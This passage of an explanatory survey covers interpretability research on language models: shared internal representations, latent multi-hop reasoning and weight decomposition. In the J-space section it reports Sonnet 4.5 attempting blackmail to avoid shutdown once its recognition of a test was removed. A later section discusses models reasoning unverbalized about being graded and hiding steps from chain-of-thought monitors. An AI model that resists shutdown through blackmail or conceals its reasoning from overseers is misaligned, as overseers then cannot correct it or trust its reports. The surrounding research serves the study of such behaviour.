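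They also compared the pipeline with human annotators on 15 graphs. A language model was given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81 percent of the time with the pipeline's groups (using the 50 most influential features), 67 percent with the human groups and 22 percent with random ones. This test favoured the pipeline, which forms its groups from the same kind of description. When the language model had to recognise texts that activated a group, the pipeline's groups and the human groups both scored about 82 percent.

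Finally, Patel and colleagues built and annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text. Another language model selected ten for human review, and the researchers found two interesting. In the first, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the prompt never mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model had planned to mention the river, but it may simply associate the phrase "North Fork" with rivers. In the second, features for several Academy Award categories were active at once, as if the model were preparing several possible endings. Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs by hand, so it is unknown how many useful cases the screening missed.

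This pipeline ignores where each feature sits in the network and how features influence one another. Its labels for arithmetic were also too coarse to reveal the known pathways. It can therefore find features that probably contribute to an answer more easily than it can show how they combine.

### A shared internal space

In the Dallas graph, the Texas features feed into the part of the network that names capitals, but the model could also use "Texas" to answer a question about the state's governor or neighbours. If every use needed its own version of "Texas", a network would have trouble with combinations it wasn't trained on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that models write some intermediate results in a common format that many later parts can read.

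The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that specialised processes in the brain share information by posting it to a common workspace. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, questioned the Anthropic team before publication. They note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the team changed its report partly in response. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

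To find the shared results, they developed the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect what the model says at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final residual stream ÷ change in the stream at this layer)

Applying J to the activity at a layer gives a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from the effect in one context. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. The shared space, called the J-space, consists of activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express together. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity.

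The researchers tested whether models reason with the contents of this space. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent in Haiku 4.5. The model seems to have used the animal to work out the answer, because swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contained information about the number six.

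In another test, the researchers built a representation of each middle step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation, but swapping it redirected the answer on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest redirected the answer on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

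The most direct test of sharing applied the same swap to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap, so the results support a shared format for only some concepts.

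Many processes bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, across the widest range of layers they tried, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on classifying sentiment and extracting answers from a text barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

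These results suggest that a network can combine skills in at least two ways. For a practised task, one part may pass its result to another through a dedicated route. When the prompt determines how a result is used, the model tends to put it in the shared space, where many parts can use it. This would help explain how models handle new combinations of skills. It would also make the shared space a poor target for disabling one dangerous skill, because removing the space would impair many harmless tasks.

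Reading the space may be more useful for safety. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 could try to avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. As the model read the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test therefore contributed to the model's decision, and a developer who looked only at the original answers would have missed the risk.

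The lens needs just one matrix multiplication per layer, so it is practical for longer transcripts, and Gurnee and colleagues used it on conversations of up to about 8,000 tokens. However, they cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they warn that a harmful behaviour could become so practised that it bypasses the space. The lens also identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. During a program repair, it might show that the model had detected a bug and was evaluating a change to the code, but not whether the bug was the reason for the change.

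## Joining facts without writing out the steps

The attribution graph for the Dallas question traced how one model correctly joined two facts through a bridge entity, Texas. To measure how often models can do this, researchers ask many models thousands of similar questions and count the correct answers. They call these two-hop questions, or multi-hop questions if they may involve more than two facts.

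In most of these tests, the model must answer immediately. If it could first write "Dallas is in Texas", it could read that back and would then only need to answer a simple question about Texas. Without writing this down, it has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and use that fact internally, a process called latent reasoning.

A model may also fail because it doesn't know one of the facts. Researchers therefore concentrate on questions whose separate facts the model can supply when asked for them one at a time. The compositionality gap is the share of those questions that it still gets wrong:

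gap = 1 − (questions with every fact and the combination right ÷ questions with every fact right)

If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 120 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40 percent.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on 18 kinds of task, such as finding the birth year of a book's author or translating a word's opposite into Spanish. On four of these tasks, the gap was 72 percent for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights and 39 percent for one with 405 billion. The gains from size shrank as the models grew, and the gap was no smaller for an instruction-tuned 405-billion model than for the 70-billion one. GPT-4o had a gap of 49 percent. The reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, but it could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, so its result doesn't measure latent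 reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current frontier models.

Longer chains are harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions with two to four hops by whether two older models knew the separate facts. Their counts give these success rates for questions where the model knew every fact:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
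|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

The decline is smaller than the product rule would predict. A two-hop question needs one join and a four-hop question needs three. If every join succeeded independently 59 percent of the time, Llama would get only 21 percent of the four-hop questions right. One possible reason is that Llama answers some of the long questions without joining any facts.

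### Ruling out memory and guesswork

To answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model is supposed to find her birth year, 1984, and then the host of that year's Games, which were in Los Angeles. But it could also produce the correct answer, "United States", without using the year, either because the actress and the country appear together in so much text or because "United States" is a common way to complete a phrase like "hosted in the country of".

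Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85 percent of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. They built a stricter set from facts that are each well known but that few texts would combine, such as a person's year of birth and the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. They wrote about 100,000 questions and removed every one whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents, which left 7,232.

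The documents came from public collections, because the companies behind most leading models keep their training data secret. A pair that never appears together in the public documents could still appear together in the secret ones, so the researchers repeated the check on the whole web with Google Search. The high scores on certain kinds of question remained. The researchers also excluded questions that a model might guess without considering the starting point, and cases where the model wrote the bridge entity before the answer.

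The tests covered 41 models from nine families. When the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, the best models correctly answered more than 80 percent of the questions whose separate facts they knew. When the bridge entity was a year, they answered 5 or 6 percent. Larger models were only slightly better at latent reasoning. When the models could write out the steps, they scored much higher, and the kind of bridge entity mattered far less.

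About 96 percent of the questions in the filtered set go through a year, and only 166 go through a country. A model that knew all the separate facts and matched the best score on each kind would score about 8 percent on the two kinds combined, so a single overall score would hide its success with countries. The 80 percent figure for countries is based on at most 166 questions.

### Teaching a model invented facts

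In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts, which could not have appeared in a model's pre-training data, separately or together. They made up 693 pairs of facts following the pattern "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the sets, the training data included the two facts, the combined question answered step by step, and the combined question answered immediately. This was meant to teach the model to join facts without writing out the steps. For the other 243 sets, the training data contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test. Each item was written in 30 phrasings, which made 68,580 training examples.

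The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts almost perfectly and could usually answer the new combined questions if they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure were not close to the right answer either, since they gave the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

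Models did better when one of the two facts was real. After training on the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. It had learned about Python's creator in pre-training and about Kevin much later, in a separate document, so it could hardly have memorised the combination. Balesni and colleagues take this as definite evidence that language models can reason latently over two hops. Models also succeeded with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

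Each of these results would be misleading without the others. A researcher who asked only about real people might credit a model with a general ability when the model is relying on facts that occur together in its training data. A researcher who used only invented facts might conclude that models can never join facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues warn that this second mistake could make developers too confident in supervising models through their written reasoning.

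### Finding the middle step too late

One explanation for the failures is the order of a transformer's layers. To compute each token, a model goes through its layers once, from first to last. Suppose it has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and that layer 20 stores the fact that John Lennon performed the song, while layer 10 stores the fact that he was married to Yoko Ono. By the time the model has found Lennon, it has passed the layer where it could look up his wife. If it writes "John Lennon" first, it goes through all the layers again for the next token and can use the second fact then.

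Some evidence suggests that models sometimes fail multi-hop questions because they find the bridge entity too late. Liu and colleagues describe earlier experiments, including one by Biran and colleagues, in which researchers copied internal activity from later layers, or from single-fact questions, into earlier layers. The models then answered more multi-hop questions correctly.

But the order of storage cannot explain the failures with invented facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the lower layers on the first facts, with the rest of the network frozen, and a higher group of layers on the second facts. They then trained all the layers on combined questions. Accuracy stayed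 close to chance, even when they added a training signal that pushed the model to represent the bridge entity in layer 10 of 32.

Liu and colleagues questioned whether the steps follow the order of the question. They used Patchscopes, a technique that copies the activity at one word and layer into a placeholder in another prompt. The model's response to that prompt gives an indication of what the activity contained. They applied the technique to questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity could be read.

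With two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama, the bridge entity became readable at the subject's name in layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the last word of the question in layer 10.1. With four-hop questions, the answer became readable before even the first bridge entity. The answer was readable at the last word in layer 4.2, but the first bridge entity did not become readable at the subject's name until layer 5.6, or at the last word until layer 19.4.

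Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at several words in the question, including facts that belong to later hops. In their account, this early recall works like a hunch, and later attention layers then select the best candidate. When they disrupted activity at different words and layers, they found that early recall affected the answer more in the weaker model and in longer questions.

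This account is plausible, but a shortcut would produce the same pattern, because the model can also guess early from familiar associations. The questions were about real people and places, and the researchers analysed only correct answers, so some may have come from such guesses. Their account treats shortcuts as a case of early recall. The text that Patchscopes produces from early layers is also noisy, although the reversal in Llama's four-hop questions remained after they filtered it. Since the reversal did not occur with two hops, the model may still answer questions like the one about Dallas one step after another.

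### Answers with no visible middle step

Some correct answers seem to involve no bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined correct answers by Llama 3 3B with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies the network's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer and ranks words by the resulting scores.

When the model turned a word into its opposite and then into Spanish, the lens showed both steps. For "bogus", a clear signal for "authentic" came before the one for "auténtico". But when the model went from a film to its director's year of birth, the lens showed no sign of the director. The pattern could differ even between very similar tasks, such as adding 10 to a number and doubling it versus adding 100 and doubling it. In 82 percent of individual answers, the signal for an intermediate result was either strong or almost absent.

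The direct method did not seem much worse. The strength of the signal for the middle step explained only 22 percent of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The signal's strength was more closely related to how the model represents the inputs and answers. For some relations, adding one fixed list of numbers to the list that represents any input gives something close to the list that represents the right answer, which Khandelwal and Pavlick call a translation. The signal was weaker in tasks that a translation fitted better, and this fit explained 65 percent of the variation in the signal's strength between tasks.

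That relationship may look stronger than it is. The researchers scored a translation by how close it came to the first token of the answer. Years of birth have similar first tokens, so a translation close to any plausible year could score well without distinguishing one film from another. The lens can also miss a middle step that the network represents in an unusual form, so the researchers tried a second way of reading the internal activity and also changed the activity directly. Both checks supported the distinction between the two methods.

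The model may answer directly because it has memorised a link from the film to the year. The result is the same for a map of composition, because the model can perform the combined task without using one of the skills the task appears to need. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Yao and colleagues in which models could still answer certain multi-hop questions after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

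### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Two studies from 2026 trained models from scratch to find out what is missing when a model knows two facts but cannot join them. The first, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026), used 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical question was "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

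The researchers divided the people into two groups, with all friends and enemies inside the same group. They trained the model on ordinary biographies of everyone and, for one group, also on sentences that combined two facts. Some of these sentences were implicit, giving, for example, the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend, and others were explicit and included the name. The researchers then trained the model to answer questions about three-quarters of the people in this group, and tested it on the remaining quarter and the whole of the other group.

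| Combined sentences in pre-training | Two-hop accuracy, people in combined sentences | Two-hop accuracy, other people | Single-fact accuracy, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% | 93% |
| Explicit | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Implicit | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Both kinds | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Both kinds, in sentences and as database entries | 76% | 1% | 82% |

Combined sentences helped a great deal, but only with the people they were about. Larger models did no better without them. Poor recall of single facts cannot be the main reason for the failures on people without combined sentences. In one run with a Llama-style network, the model recalled 99 percent of the single facts about those people but answered 1 percent of the two-hop questions. Poor recall could have contributed with some kinds of extra text, which made the model worse at recalling those facts.

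An implicit sentence states the combined fact outright, so the model may have memorized some of the answers it got right. Karmim and colleagues think the training created links for particular people rather than teaching a general method of joining facts. The three-hop results fit that interpretation, since accuracy was 1 or 2 percent in every condition, even for people whose facts the model could join two at a time.

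The poor result for explicit sentences is harder to reconcile with the earlier work, in which models could join two invented facts that appeared in the same document. The models in that study were far larger and had already been trained on ordinary text, which may have taught them to use such documents.

Since both facts in a question came from the same group, this experiment cannot show which of the two caused the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on abstract facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". The network saw every fact alone, but only some of the facts also appeared in training questions that combined two. The test used new combinations:

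| First fact | Second fact | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Also used in combinations | Also used in combinations | Perfect |
| Seen only alone | Also used in combinations | Partial success, which came later |
| Also used in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

What mattered was whether the model had already practised using the second fact as a second step.

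To see why, the researchers looked for the bridge entity inside the network and found that it had formed by layer 5. They then replaced its representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, the swap usually made the answer wrong. Later, the model could use representations from either source, and whenever the swaps worked better, the model also did better on the matching kind of question. The network had gradually developed a shared representation of each entity, whichever fact led to it, which explains why the model can use an unpractised first fact.

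The second fact causes trouble because the upper layers have not learned to look it up. When the input is a single fact, such as "Hay, birthplace", the lower layers can find "Showing" by themselves, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the final layer's activity from layer 5 with a linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers look up facts only in two-hop questions.

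The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they trained only the upper layers further, giving those layers the facts they had failed to use as internal activity instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on the questions that had been near chance, without showing the model any new combinations. The second remedy was a looped network, in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the same layers process the question twice. What the network learns about looking up a fact in the first half is then available in the second. The looped network succeeded on all four kinds of question.

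These findings suggest an explanation for the results with invented facts. When both facts were new, the model had never used the second as a second step. Putting the second fact in a higher layer would not have helped if that layer had learned to respond only to the words of a question. In the Python example, only the first fact was new, and the model's training text probably included many sentences that refer to Python indirectly and then rely on a fact about it. The same may be true of countries, which are unstated middle steps in many kinds of text, while few texts use a year of birth to identify a Nobel laureate. This explanation is an inference across very different experiments, since the network of Zhang and colleagues had only eight layers and learned from symbols. It agrees with the training experiments on skills, in which models trained on two operations separately often could not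 combine them.

It also means that the result of a latent reasoning test on one set of facts may not carry over to another. A developer might fine-tune a model on new technical information and find that it cannot combine the new facts without writing out the steps. That result is weak evidence about whether the model can combine facts from pre-training this way, and perhaps about whether it could combine the new facts after further training in using them.

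### What a reader of the model's reasoning can miss

Developers can supervise an AI agent by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, or by having another model read it. This method is appealing because the reasoning is in ordinary language, but it can catch only the steps the model writes down. Balesni and colleagues explain that much of the interest in two-hop questions, which require joining two facts, comes from a hope that models need to reason in writing. If a model could not join even two facts without writing out the steps, it would have to write out the long chains of reasoning behind a serious harm.

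The evidence only partly supports this hope. Success rates fall as chains get longer, and the models from 2025 and earlier usually did much better when they could write out the steps. However, the clearest failures involve facts that a model learned separately and has to recall from its weights. An agent often has the relevant facts in its prompt, and the models could join even two invented facts when both were in the prompt. While repairing a program, an agent might read in one file that a function never checks the length of its input, and in another that the input comes from the internet. Together, these facts reveal a possible way to break in, and the agent might join them without writing anything about it.

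Recent models also leave some of their reasoning unwritten on subjects that matter for safety. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic states that the model reasons at significant rates about being graded, and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized". Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models it has tested at controlling the content of its written reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the next system card, reports that Anthropic again found stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.2, but not strong enough to invalidate its arguments about the risk.

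These abilities differ from the one that two-hop questions measure. A model can detect that it is in a test without joining a chain of facts, and it can keep one topic out of its written reasoning while still needing to write out the rest. The combination is more worrying, because a model that could work out a harmful step without writing it down, and could control what it does write, could produce reasoning that looks complete and harmless to a reader.

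Balesni and colleagues therefore recommend testing the supervision itself. An agent attempts whole tasks, including harmful ones, while another model reads its reasoning, and the developer counts how often that model catches the misbehaviour. The test accounts for whatever the agent does silently, even if nobody knows how it does it. But it covers only the tasks the developer chose, and an agent that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

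Reading the internal activity as well, for instance with the Jacobian lens, could reveal some of what the text leaves out. But this works only if the network represents the middle step in a form the lens can detect, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found no such step for the questions about films and their directors.

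## Listing the parts of a whole network

Circuit searches and attribution graphs start from a task or prompt that a researcher chose. The alternative is to divide the whole network into parts first, then use their connections to see how they combine. If this worked, a developer could look for dangerous combinations before any prompt triggered them.

Transcoders list features for an entire model, but a transcoder is a separate network that imitates the original, and its features don't correspond to particular weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that this makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or to predict what the model will do with unfamiliar text. Their alternative, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), divides up the original model's weights.

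### Splitting the weights

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices, which are grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called parameter subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent has rank one, which means it measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and adds that amount of another direction, u, to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts in superposition. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

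Many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. For example, a matrix that returns two numbers unchanged could be split into one subcomponent that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into one that handles their average and another that handles their difference. VPD therefore needs further conditions to choose between these sets.

One condition is that each input should need as few subcomponents as possible. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model that has stored the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. On a prompt that needs neither fact, removing the weights that store them should make no difference. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents are needed at each token. It gives each one a causal importance between 0 and 1, and training pushes these scores down. A score of 0 means that the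 subcomponent can be switched off, fully or partly, without changing the model's output, and a score of 1 means that it has to stay on.

The scores also have to be right. To check them, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a number m, called a mask, which can lie anywhere between its importance g and 1. Leaving aside the remainder, the altered matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ, where g ≤ m ≤ 1

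Training penalises any difference between the output with these altered matrices and the original output. It also penalises subcomponents that matter on many inputs, which favours splitting up a piece that does several unrelated jobs.

### Why the masks are adversarial

Suppose that on some prompt, subcomponent A raises a word's score by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5. A test that removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would count both A and B as unimportant. VPD requires the output to stay the same when researchers remove any combination of the unimportant subcomponents, so it has to count both A and B as important.

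Nobody can test every combination, because 9,000 unimportant subcomponents would have 2^9000 of them. Random masks would catch the case of A and B, but they are poor at catching many small effects that cancel. Suppose 50 subcomponents each raise a word's score by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1. Random masks leave similar amounts of both groups, so the score typically shifts by only about 3. Masks that keep the first group and remove the second shift it by 50. VPD therefore also uses adversarial masks, which it repeatedly adjusts to increase the error. It then trains the subcomponents and their scores to keep the error low under those masks.

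The requirement also means that if either of two subcomponents can do a job on a given prompt, at least one of them has to count as important, because removing both stops the job. But training also keeps importance scores low, so the other may appear to do nothing on that prompt.

VPD also seems to avoid identifying parts that the network doesn't have. Transcoders with room for more features tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. VPD discourages this because the masks can switch the extra pieces back on, which spoils the output. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, VPD used about the same number each time.

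### What the decomposition contained

The researchers tested VPD on a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back, which hold more than half of the weights. They made 38,912 subcomponents available, and the decomposition used 9,972 of them. On average, about 2 percent of those used (205) mattered at any one token.

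The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of subcomponents switched on and the rest left out. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it performed equally well.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
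| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The subcomponents that VPD counts as important therefore account for much of the model's behaviour, but they leave out a good deal of what it learned late in training. VPD also withstands only a limited search for harmful masks. The model's predictions had diverged from the original by 0.83 on the researchers' measure after 20 search steps, and by 25 after 160 steps, when the researchers say the decomposition is clearly not robust. They add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Even so, a developer could not yet rely on VPD to show that a group of parts is irrelevant in every combination.

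With the usual training for each method, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting those parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce activity layer by layer. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD was no longer consistently better, although its performance depended less on the choice of training objective. VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1. They measured interpretability by asking a language model to pick out the one text in a group that did not activate a part that all the others activated.

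VPD's clearest advantage is that it covers attention, which attribution graphs based on transcoders take as given. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position it can draw on. VPD splits the matrices that produce queries and keys, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score = sum over all pairs of (query activity × fit between the pair × key activity)

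In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent responds to forms of the verb "to be", and one key subcomponent responds to words that often come before such verbs, such as "there". The layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs, few enough to examine individually. Most of these subcomponents are spread across several attention heads, so a researcher studying one head at a time would see only fragments of them.

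Braun and colleagues also built attribution graphs from subcomponents. One graph shows how the model predicted "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One route carried information about gender from "princess" through attention, while another responded to "lost" and promoted pronouns that could follow it, including "her". This is a simple case of two component skills acting on the same output, but the graph describes only one prompt. A list of parts makes such graphs easier to build but does not replace them.

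In another test, the researchers edited a subcomponent that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(". They changed what it writes to the residual stream so that it promotes the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as shocked faces without further training. According to Goodfire, the edit's side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning performed better. This is good evidence that the subcomponent does what its label suggests. A harmful capability that depends on hundreds of subcomponents would be much harder to edit.

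### Decomposing only part of the network

Decomposing every matrix takes a lot of computation, even for a small model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a version that needs less computation. They choose a set of inputs, which can be a few prompts or a large subtask, and look only for the components that process those inputs. A single large component represents everything the network does with other inputs.

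With this method, they extracted the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The extraction took about 7 percent of the computation used to decompose the whole transformer. In a 12-layer transformer, they removed some memorised sequences and changed others, with negligible effects on other inputs.

The targeted version loses the main advantage of a complete list, because a researcher again has to decide in advance what to look for. But it may suit a developer who already has a particular danger in mind. For example, they could decompose the network once on examples of breaking into computers and once on examples of ordinary program repair, then check how many components the two tasks share. Memorised sequences are an easier case, because a network may store them fairly separately from everything else.

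### Connections that look important but do nothing

A researcher who had a complete, correctly labeled list of parts would next read from the weights which parts affect which others. If the parts communicate through the residual stream, the strength of a direct connection depends on how well the direction the first part writes lines up with the direction the second part reads.

Superposition makes these strengths misleading, because a concept can affect parts that read other concepts sharing its neurons, even if the concepts are unrelated. Researchers at Anthropic call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's performance. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), they looked for these connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder and calculated the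 strength of every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million connections, all passing through a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The prediction combines a direct path from the current token, a path through attention and a path through the MLP block. Each path on its own gives its highest score to a different wrong answer. The direct path most strongly promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. "E" wins because all three paths give it a fairly high score, so looking only at the strongest connection in each path would not reveal the right answer.

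The researchers therefore measured two other properties of each connection. Helpfulness is how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove the connection. Effectiveness is how much the connection changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var(a)

Here a is the amount that the connection adds to the score of each possible next token. The variance gives more weight to more probable tokens. If a connection adds 1 to the score of a token with a 50 percent probability, its effectiveness in that context is 0.125. If a connection adds 5 to the score of a token with a 0.01 percent probability, its effectiveness is only about 0.001. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is strong but has little effect because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low.

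Removing the least effective 70 percent of connections raised the prediction error by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent of the 331 million connections is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model. Effectiveness also did not separate helpful connections from harmful ones, since the most effective connections were mostly helpful but included some harmful ones.

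Some connections can be understood only together. One feature responds to line breaks, yet its strongest positive inputs come from positions in the text rather than from the line-break token. The positions affect the feature through two paths, one direct and one through attention, which roughly cancel and leave a near-constant amount. A researcher who looked only at the direct path would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. This resembles the case of A and B, where each part has an effect alone but the two have none together.

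Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary training text, so a connection that matters only in a rare situation will score close to zero. Removing low-scoring connections makes the network easier to read, but it may also remove those the network needs for an unusual prompt. A developer looking for untested combinations can't safely assume that every ineffective connection is noise.

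### Are neurons already the right parts?

VPD and transcoders are both based on the assumption that neurons are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, challenged that assumption in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the earlier view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he co-wrote an influential study of neurons in image models in 2020, and in his 2023 project at OpenAI only about 2 percent of a language model's neurons were judged readable.

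Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the evidence. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, a mixture that seemed arbitrary. He says it detects V shapes, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy".

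In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a pole. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from his 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with 1.7 percent in 2023. The model had not changed, so much of that increase could come from better tools or a looser definition of a single meaning.

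He argues more broadly that understanding accumulates, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for a vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper. He also suggests that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, but describes this idea as highly speculative.

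Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look mixed. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active in combination with one that represents socks.

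Real networks pose the same problem as this deliberately absurd example. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, too many to check one by one. The label "pointed objects" describes what activates the neuron, but the danger depends on what later parts of the network do with its output. In Li and Subramani's work on circuits, most of the neurons that mattered in one example of a task did not matter in others. Even a correct label for every neuron would therefore not show which of them a model combines on a given occasion.

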